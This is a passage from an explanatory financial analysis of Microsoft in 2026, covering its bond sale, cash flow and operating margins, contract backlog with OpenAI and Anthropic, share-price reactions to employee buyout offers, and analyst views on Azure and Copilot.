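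Microsoft has the highest possible credit rating, AAA, so it borrows cheaply. Its new ten-year bonds pay 5.55% a year, only 0.65 percentage points more than US government debt (Atkins, 2026, *Microsoft Returns to the Bond Market to Fuel Massive Capital Spending Plans*). Investors ordered more than four times as many bonds as Microsoft was selling (Söderlund, 2026, *Storslam för Microsoft*, in Swedish), which means orders of over $100 billion.

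The bond sale shows that Microsoft wanted more cash than its operations were leaving it, but not that it had run out of other ways to pay for data centers. 金融界's *微软(MSFT.US)终于动用债券市场* (2026) quotes the company's list of possible uses for the money, which includes capital spending, share buybacks, acquisitions and repaying old debt. About $4 billion of Microsoft's 2017 bonds is due in February.

Robert Schiffman, a credit analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, thought Microsoft was borrowing by choice. "You borrow cash when you can, not when you have to," he said in an interview covered in EconoTimes' *Microsoft can fund more AI spending with debt, Robert Schiffman says* (2026). He thought the company could have issued $100 billion of bonds that day, and the orders suggest he was about right.

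The bonds are a better reason to think small savings on pay might matter. Borrowing $25 billion at 5.55% costs about $1.4 billion a year in interest. Saving $0.9 billion a year would cover the interest on about $16 billion borrowed to buy chips.

But Microsoft would still have to repay the $16 billion, and it didn't need the saving to get the loan.

### Alphabet, Meta and Amazon

Microsoft's cash position looks better next to its competitors'. Alphabet, Google's parent, had negative free cash flow of $9.07 billion in the same quarter. Meta's free cash flow was negative for the first time in more than a decade.

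It is less clear whether Amazon was burning cash. The Reuters story says all of Microsoft's large cloud competitors were, which would include Amazon, but it gives no Amazon figure, and Amazon had not yet reported its results for the quarter. Amazon had been borrowing heavily, however. Atkins reports that it sold $37 billion of bonds in a single day in March, and that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together have issued $182 billion of bonds in the US this year, almost double last year's total.

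Alphabet and Meta have also been raising money by issuing new shares, according to 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026), a Chinese financial report. Microsoft was still buying its shares back.

A company with negative free cash flow can still pay its bills from the cash it already holds. Schiffman put Alphabet's cash at about $240 billion, enough to last more than six years at its September-quarter rate of spending. Microsoft had roughly $60 billion, so by that measure Alphabet was the safer of the two.

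Meta is the more useful comparison for the buyouts. It told employees in April that job cuts would help offset its investments, about six months before it reported negative free cash flow, so it evidently decided to cut payroll before it was short of cash. Microsoft's positive free cash flow means it had other ways to pay for its data centers, but its managers may still have wanted savings to offset that spending.

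### How slow growth in operating expenses protects the margin

Data centers can lower a company's profit margin even when it can easily pay for them. They first affect **gross margin**, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, such as electricity and depreciation on servers, but before operating expenses.

The earlier examples counted all $600,000 of Alder Maps' running costs as operating expenses. Suppose instead that half pays for the servers and electricity that deliver maps to customers, and half pays for staff and offices. Next year sales grow by 20%, but the cost of serving customers grows by 30% because Alder has bought so many servers.

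| | This year | Next year, operating expenses up 20% | Next year, operating expenses up 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | $1,000,000 | $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Cost of serving customers | $300,000 | $390,000 | $390,000 |
| Gross margin | 70% | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| Operating expenses | $300,000 | $360,000 | $330,000 |
| Operating income | $400,000 | $450,000 | $480,000 |
| Operating margin | 40% | 37.5% | 40% |

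The servers reduce Alder's gross margin in both versions of next year. If operating expenses grow as fast as sales, the operating margin falls too. If Alder holds their growth to 10%, the operating margin stays at 40%, and an investor who looks only at that number won't notice that the gross margin fell.

Alder isn't in trouble in either case. Its operating income rises by $50,000 even when its margin falls, so limiting staff costs is a choice about how profitable the company should be.

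The same thing is happening at Microsoft. The year-earlier figures below use revenue of $77.7 billion from Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY 26 Q1* (2025) and operating income of $37.96 billion from Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). Microsoft's July forecast implies that operating expenses were about $15.7 billion in the year-earlier quarter, and AlphaSense reports that they have since grown 6%. The cost of revenue is revenue minus operating expenses and operating income.

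| | July to September 2025 | Share of revenue | July to September 2026 | Share of revenue | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $77.7 billion | 100% | $92.3 billion | 100% | 19% |
| Cost of revenue | $24.0 billion | 30.9% | $29.8 billion | 32.2% | 24% |
| Operating expenses | $15.7 billion | 20.2% | $16.6 billion | 18.0% | 6% |
| Operating income | $38.0 billion | 48.9% | $45.9 billion | 49.8% | 21% |

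The gross margin fell from 69% to 68%, but operating expenses fell by more as a share of revenue, so the operating margin rose by almost a point.

If operating expenses had grown 19%, in line with revenue, they would have come to $18.6 billion, and the operating margin would have dropped to 47.6%. Slow growth in these costs therefore saved Microsoft about $2 billion in one quarter, or $8 billion a year, which is about nine times what the October offer is likely to save.

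Data-center spending could put pressure on payroll most directly by squeezing Microsoft's cash and profit margins. The figures fit this explanation well, but they also fit others.

#### How much of the gap comes from payroll

If the 9,800 jobs that Microsoft shed between June 2025 and July 2026 each cost $300,000 a year, cutting them would save about $0.7 billion a quarter, or a third of the $2 billion. The true share is probably smaller, because some of that pay counted as cost of revenue and some people laid off in July would still have been on the payroll for part of the quarter.

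The rest of the gap can be explained without job cuts. Software companies often increase sales faster than operating expenses, because a program costs about the same to write whether one million people use it or two million. Microsoft was already doing this a year earlier, when its revenue rose 18% and its operating income rose 24%.

On the other hand, operating expenses include the computing power that Microsoft's researchers use, which the company gave as one reason for the 6% growth. Microsoft doesn't publish the split, but if spending on computing power grew faster than 6%, spending on everything else, including pay, must have grown by less than 6%.

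These costs also could have grown about 11%, instead of 6%, without reducing Microsoft's operating margin from its level a year earlier. They came in about $0.2 billion below the company's July forecast. Microsoft seems to have been careful with its spending in general, or perhaps preparing for harder quarters, rather than struggling to defend its margin in September 2026.

#### Why the gross margin is falling

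Microsoft's gross margin fell as a percentage of revenue, but its gross profit in dollars rose 17% from a year earlier. That left the company with about $9 billion more after the cost of serving customers.

Much of the decline comes from the growth of Azure, which rents out computers and earns less profit per dollar of sales than software does. The gross margin of Microsoft's cloud business was 66% in the quarter, while VectorShift's *2026 q1* lists 68% for the year before. The margin fell even though Azure's own products had become more profitable. Growth in a lower-margin business is rarely a reason for a company to cut staff elsewhere.

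A manager whose bonus or reputation depended on the margin might see it differently, of course.

#### The forecast for October to December

The pressure on Microsoft's margins is increasing. According to AlphaSense, Microsoft expects revenue to grow 18% to 19% in the October to December quarter, while the cost of revenue grows 26% to 27% and operating expenses grow 9%. It expects its operating margin to be slightly lower than a year earlier. At the midpoints of those forecasts, the operating margin would be about 47% and the cost of revenue would be 34% of sales.

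So slow growth in operating expenses will no longer fully offset the cost of the data centers.

The buyouts are partly responsible for the weaker quarter. Hood included an estimate of their cost in the forecast. If severance came to $450 million, which is only a guess, it would lower the quarter's margin by about half a percentage point and could account for much of the decline. Postponing the offer would have better protected the margin in late 2026, although a manager worried about fiscal 2028 might accept a worse quarter now.

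On the October call, Hood said revenue growth was the best way to keep Microsoft's margin at 50%, according to 格隆汇. A finance chief would be expected to tell investors that in public, and it doesn't rule out savings on pay. But it agrees with the table, since revenue growth of 19% raised operating income far more than any plausible number of buyouts could.

### The $677 billion backlog

Revenue growth will solve the problem only if customers keep buying, and many have already signed contracts. Microsoft's commercial remaining performance obligation, the revenue it has under contract but hasn't yet earned, was $677 billion at the end of September, up 73% in a year. The company expects to earn about 30% of that, or roughly $200 billion, within twelve months, which is more than half of a year's revenue at its current rate.

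A large part of the backlog depends on one customer, OpenAI. CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings* put the backlog at $392 billion a year earlier. That total excluded a further $250 billion that OpenAI had just committed, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *Microsoft Corporation Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call*. The backlog has since grown by $285 billion, so OpenAI's commitment could account for most of the increase.

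Microsoft's backlog was $678 billion in June 2026, up 84% in a year, or 25% excluding OpenAI. These figures are enough to calculate a minimum for OpenAI's share, even if Microsoft doesn't state it.

1. Growth of 84% means that the backlog was about $368 billion in June 2025.
2. Suppose that none of the $368 billion was OpenAI's. Growth of 25% would take it to about $461 billion by June 2026.
3. The remaining $217 billion, or 32% of the total, must then be OpenAI's.

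If OpenAI already had contracts in the June 2025 figure, its share in 2026 is higher than 32%.

Anthropic has committed to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing power between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity, Herrera reported, citing Anthropic's prospectus. If the September backlog includes all of that commitment, the two companies account for close to 40% of the backlog.

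Microsoft's current sales are much less concentrated. Customers other than the companies that develop the most advanced AI models provided nearly 90% of its $214 billion in cloud revenue in fiscal 2026. Hood told investors in July that those customers had also provided all of the backlog's growth since the previous quarter.

The backlog is good evidence that Microsoft is building data centers to meet existing demand, but weaker evidence that its profit margin is safe. A contract for Azure computing power brings in cash but lowers the average gross margin, and OpenAI and Anthropic will have to keep growing for years to afford what they have promised to buy.

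If one of these customers failed to pay, Microsoft could rent the same chips to others, since demand currently exceeds supply. But if demand had weakened everywhere by then, Microsoft would still have to cover its existing depreciation and purchase commitments, and a cautious finance chief might want a smaller payroll before that happened. Hood has not publicly given this as a reason for the October offer.

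## How investors and analysts read the trade-off

Microsoft's shares rose 1.5% on 26 October, the day of the buyout offer, while the S&P 500 index of large US companies rose 0.7%. Investors may have liked the offer, but a gap that small could easily have come from other news.

The shares moved much more in June and July. Investors first worried about AI, including the cost of Microsoft's data centers, and then learned that Azure was growing faster than they expected.

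### The share price over a year

| Date | Event | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Record close | $542.07 |
| 1 June 2026 | Close before most of the June fall | $460.52 |
| 25 June | Near the year's low | below $350 at one point |
| 29 July | Close just before the June-quarter results | $390.54 |
| 30 July | Day after the results | about $453 |
| 13 October | New record close | $543.45 |

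The first and third prices come from *惨痛重挫→新高在望 微软股东近3个月体验“从地狱到天堂”* (东方财富网, 2026), a Chinese market report. The closes on 1 June and 29 July come from *微软下调全年资本支出预期，投资Anthropic获益32亿美元* (陆, 2026). *Акції Microsoft оновили історичний максимум і додали $1,4 трлн капіталізації* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian article relaying Bloomberg's reporting, gives the October record and a 16% rise on 30 July, which implies a price of about $453.

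Microsoft announced the spring buyout program on 23 April, when its shares were already nearly a quarter below their record. Wealth Professional's *Big tech offers US staff cash to leave* says the company is making the offer as it "contends with a sharp share-price pullback". *Microsoft's First-Ever Employee Buyout*, an automated summary on an investing website, reports that the shares fell more than 4% that day.

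The 4% figure needs a better source. If it is right, it represents roughly $120 billion of Microsoft's market value of about $3 trillion, more than a hundred times the $900 million the company expected the buyout program to cost. Investors must then have been reacting mainly to something else, or have taken the buyout as a sign of much larger problems.

Six days later, Microsoft raised its capex forecast to $190 billion and reported that Azure had grown 40% in the March quarter, above the 39% analysts expected. *Microsoft Offers Voluntary Retirements Instead of Layoffs* (2026) describes the outlook for the following quarter less favorably.

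Microsoft's shares fell 17% in June, their worst month since 2000, erasing almost $600 billion of market value. 陆 attributes the decline to worries about the size of the company's AI investment and the disruption that AI might cause.

Tsilis, in *Microsoft Earnings Preview*, explained that investors also feared AI agents would automate work that now requires several software subscriptions. If a customer needs 80 office workers instead of 100, Microsoft sells it 20 fewer subscriptions. This second worry has little to do with the cost of data centers.

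Tsilis wrote that Salesforce and ServiceNow, which sell business software, had struggled because of the same fear of AI agents. Both spend far less than Microsoft on data centers, so capital spending probably doesn't explain the whole fall in Microsoft's shares. Cutting payroll would not have done much to ease that fear.

Microsoft's shares closed 15% lower on 29 July than on 1 June, but they had been recovering since late June. Microsoft announced its layoff of 4,800 people on 6 July, early in that recovery. The dates alone give equal support to the claims that the low share price led to the layoffs and that the layoffs lifted the share price.

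The June-quarter results came out on the evening of 29 July. The shares rose about 9% in after-hours trading and finished the next day 16% higher. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft's stock rises 9% on strong Azure revenue growth* (2026) suggested that investors were relieved that Microsoft, unlike some rivals, had not raised its spending plans. The capex forecast fell to $175 billion that day, but only because of the change in lease accounting.

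Profit was also well above forecast, at $4.74 a share against an expected $4.24. Unusual gains, mostly on Microsoft's stake in Anthropic, added 27 cents, so the company would have beaten the forecast without them.

The spring buyout program helped the results slightly because it cost less than Microsoft expected. But the program's whole budget was $900 million, while the 16% rise in the share price added about $460 billion to the company's value.

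At the October record, Microsoft was worth just over $4 trillion. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft’s wild ride*, put the gain since late June at about $1.4 trillion and noted that the rebound had sped up after the July report on Azure.

Microsoft's shares rose about 4% after hours on the next results, on 28 October, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat*. The next day's move can be quite different from this early reaction, as it was in July. *Microsoft-Aktie vor Rekordhoch* (2026), a German headline from 29 October, described the shares as approaching a record. By 24 November they were 11% below their record, according to Prior (2026), in *Microsoft (NASDAQ*.

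### What happened on 26 October

Economists often estimate how investors reacted to a piece of news by subtracting the market's move from the stock's. Microsoft rose 1.5% and the S&P 500 rose 0.7%, which leaves 0.8 percentage points. Economists then check whether a gap of that size is unusual.

Microsoft's share-price change was not unusual that day. Kiplinger's *Stocks Start a Big Week With Solid Gains* lists the changes for the Magnificent Seven, a group of large technology companies.

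| Company | Change on 26 October | Gap from the S&P 500, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | +5.2% | +4.5 |
| Nvidia | +2.4% | +1.7 |
| Microsoft | +1.5% | +0.8 |
| Amazon | +0.4% | −0.3 |
| Alphabet | −1.1% | −1.8 |
| Apple | −1.1% | −1.8 |
| Meta | −1.9% | −2.6 |

Five of the other six moved further from the index than Microsoft did, without a buyout offer to explain it.

Another good explanation for the rise in Microsoft's shares is that Anthropic, which Microsoft partly owns, filed for an initial public offering that day. Kiplinger credited the filing with reviving investors' interest in AI companies. Microsoft had recorded a $3.2 billion gain on its stake in the June quarter, when Anthropic's valuation rose from $350 billion to $900 billion.

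Some investors were probably also buying ahead of the results due two days later. Analysts at the investment bank Stifel expected Azure to grow faster than the consensus forecast, so anyone who agreed with them had a reason to buy on Monday, whatever they thought of the buyouts.

The 0.8-point gap is small enough for the offer to have contributed to it. Microsoft was worth about $3.8 trillion, so the gap amounts to about $30 billion. If 3,000 people leave and Microsoft never replaces them, the savings might be worth $19 billion to shareholders. The offer could account for more than half of the gap, but only if it came as a complete surprise and investors believed the savings would last.

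Investors had some warning, because Coleman wrote in July that Microsoft would keep considering voluntary programs. When investors expect news, the share price reflects some of its effect before the announcement.

Suppose a share in Alder Maps, the invented map company, is worth $100 without buyouts and $101 with them. Investors think there is an 80% chance that Alder will offer buyouts, so they already pay $100.80. When Alder announces the offer, the price rises to $101, a gain of only 0.2%, although the buyouts raise the share's value by 1%.

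If investors had been equally confident of a larger round, worth $2 a share, they would have been paying $101.60, and the same announcement would have lowered the price to $101. A share price can fall after good news, which is one reason the reported drop in April would be weak evidence of whether investors liked the spring program.

Minute-by-minute trading data from around the announcement would be better evidence than the daily price change. But even a precise measurement would show only what investors thought of the offer, and Microsoft's managers may have had other reasons for making it. The share price would rise whether investors welcomed lower costs or took the offer as a sign that AI agents were working well inside the company.

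Investors were nervous about the cost of AI that week. *Wall Street rises as AI stocks keep swinging*, an Associated Press report (Choe, 2026), attributed the swings in AI stocks to worries that expensive borrowing threatened the industry's boom. Meta had just outlined plans to raise $35 billion by selling shares to help pay for its AI investments.

Investors' nervousness gave Microsoft a reason to look careful with money. But it could reassure them much more effectively by reporting strong cash flow, as it did two days later.

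### Comments on the buyouts

News reports on the buyouts quoted a lawyer, an economist and people in the software business. Investment banks send most of their analysts' notes to paying clients, so share analysts and fund managers may have discussed the offer without press coverage. Still, the public argument that investors pushed Microsoft into the buyouts seems to rest more on commentators' inferences than on shareholders' requests for job cuts.

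#### Cost discipline that helps pay for growth

The clearest version of this view is an April article for investors, *Microsoft: The Voluntary Buyout Is A Warning Shot Before Earnings*, which described the spring buyout program as a response to concerns about rising capital spending and its effect on margins and free cash flow. An automated summary of the article called the program a "sentiment and margin-management signal".

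Calling the buyouts a "signal" answers the objection that they save little. If managers are willing to pay long-serving colleagues to leave, an investor might expect them to be strict about other costs too. Such discipline could be worth far more than the salaries of the people who leave.

At the time, Microsoft's cloud and sales teams were under freezes on spending and hiring, and the company had removed layers of management, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft tops Wall Street expectations, reports accelerating Azure growth*. The article supports the idea that the spring buyout program was part of a wider effort to limit spending, but it doesn't show that managers made that effort to please shareholders.

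As a signal to investors, the October offer was odd, because Microsoft announced from the start that it expected few people to accept.

CRN's *Microsoft Reveals Upcoming Employee Buyouts As Q3 Earnings Near* quotes the chief executive of a company that sells Microsoft products, who saw the spring buyouts as a move toward an "AI-first, efficiency-driven model". The executive has a business interest in Microsoft's success but doesn't necessarily own its shares. "Efficiency" could also mean getting more work from AI, a different motive from saving money for data centers.

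#### Savings too small to be the reason

Azhar, who publishes a technology newsletter rather than share ratings, rejects the argument that Microsoft "needs to cut staff to pay for data centers", although capital spending was forecast at $170 billion, up from $23 billion five years earlier. The article's subtitle describes Microsoft as having "the fattest margins in its history".

If 3,000 employees left, Microsoft would save the equivalent of about 0.5% of one year's capital spending. An investor who values the buyouts as a signal can accept that figure and still think Microsoft made the offer to cut costs.

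#### The risk of losing experienced people

Saving on pay can cause problems that appear later. Tech Brew (2026) wrote in April that "the old guard is being ushered out", or choosing to leave, while Microsoft's AI products "struggle to stand out". The danger for an investor would be that Microsoft loses the people who understand its older software before the new products earn enough to replace it.

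The spring program carried more of this risk than the October offer because its age and service requirement limited it to experienced employees. Several senior executives were also retiring around that time. GeekWire lists Rajesh Jha, who ran the Experiences and Devices group, Julia Liuson, who led the developer tools division, and Phil Spencer of Xbox.

About 30% of the 8,750 eligible employees accepted the spring program, or a little over 1% of Microsoft's staff. Outsiders can't tell how many of them knew things that nobody else did, so the concern about lost knowledge is reasonable but hard to test. Good results in September don't settle it either, since most of the Azure capacity Microsoft sold that quarter came from work done years earlier.

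#### Analysts' ratings before the October offer

On 13 October, 68 of the 72 analysts Bloomberg tracks recommended buying Microsoft's shares and none recommended selling, according to InternetUA. Their average 12-month price target was $584, roughly 8% above that day's price.

Analysts at investment banks have some reason to rate companies generously, because their employers may earn fees when a company sells shares or bonds, and a harsh rating can spoil that relationship. Even allowing for that bias, it is hard to argue from those ratings that analysts were pressing Microsoft to cut jobs in October.

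Microsoft's managers may have felt some pressure. The shares had gained 12% since the start of the year, less than the 14% for the S&P 500 and much less than the 21% for the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies. Microsoft had also trailed Nvidia and Apple.

### Azure and Copilot as tests of the spending

Analysts who discussed the spending mostly wanted evidence that customers would pay for what Microsoft was building. In January, GeekWire reported that one analyst called the coming results a "prove it" moment, with investors looking for cloud growth that would justify the AI investments. In October, Kiplinger reported that Stifel expected markets to watch free cash flow and capex as well, with particular attention to Azure. Both comments were about data centers and sales, not the buyouts.

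Azure has done well by that standard. Its revenue grew 40% in the March quarter, 43% in the June quarter and 48% in the September quarter.

The September figure was good but less surprising than it looked. Wheatley reported Azure revenue of $33.17 billion against an expected $32.32 billion. Growth of 48% implies revenue of about $22.4 billion a year earlier, so the expected amount would have meant growth of only 44%. But Kiplinger put the consensus at 46% to 48%, which places the actual growth at the top of the expected range.

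Microsoft had never published Azure's quarterly revenue before, so analysts were probably guessing at the figure they started from. Azure's growth reached the top of the range they expected but did not exceed it.

Azure brought in about $10.8 billion more in the September quarter than a year earlier, or $43 billion at an annual rate. Microsoft's capex over the four quarters to September was $155.6 billion. If the chips last six years, depreciation on those purchases will be roughly $22 billion a year, about half of the extra revenue.

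If the chips last only four years, depreciation will be about $31 billion. Microsoft also has to pay for electricity and staff from the same revenue. But some of the equipment was not yet running in September, and some serves products other than Azure. The comparison is encouraging for Microsoft, but it is not enough to calculate the profit on the data centers.

Azure's growth also depends on how Microsoft divides its chips. Nadella told investors in July that chips assigned to research teams are not available to cloud customers, SiliconANGLE reported. Microsoft could therefore raise Azure's growth for a while by giving its researchers fewer chips, and investors would not see the effects on research until later.

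Analysts at Deutsche Bank had a different concern. In a July note, they warned of "concentration risk" from Microsoft's close relationship with OpenAI. Stifel expected faster growth in Azure OpenAI, the service through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to its own customers, to help Azure beat its October forecast. If that was right, some of the growth that reassured investors depended on OpenAI's models. (SiliconANGLE puts OpenAI's share of an earlier $625 billion backlog at $45 billion. It probably should be 45%, since OpenAI accounted for at least 32% of the backlog in June.)

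Copilot is harder to judge. Microsoft 365 Copilot had passed 30 million paid seats (subscriptions for one person) by July, according to the annual report that Tsai quotes. That is about 7% of the 450 million Microsoft 365 customers reported in the spring, roughly double the share reported in April.

In October, Nadella told analysts that the number of people using Microsoft 365 Copilot had jumped 50% in one quarter but declined to update the number of paid seats. If a company buys 1,000 seats and 400 employees use them, usage can rise 50%, to 600 people, without Microsoft selling another seat. Hood did say that a new office-software bundle, Microsoft 365 E7, had already reached millions of seats.

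The October results therefore gave investors good evidence about Azure but incomplete evidence about Copilot. The Irish Times' *Microsoft’s cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* (2026) emphasized Azure and the strength of Microsoft's finances compared with those of other heavy spenders. In November, after meetings at Microsoft's Ignite conference, the investment bank Jefferies judged that the company could withstand a slowdown in AI spending and gain market share, according to Proactive's *Microsoft well positioned to weather AI slowdown, says Jefferies after Ignite meetings* (2026).

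Rebecca Wettemann, an analyst at the research firm Valoir, said the July results had calmed fears about the spending but added, "We still need to see real ROI" (return on investment), for customers as well as for Microsoft. That is a higher standard than Azure growth or Copilot sales. Azure revenue measures how much customers spend on computing power, not what they gain from it. Wettemann also said some companies that had already paid for failed AI projects were hesitating to start new ones.
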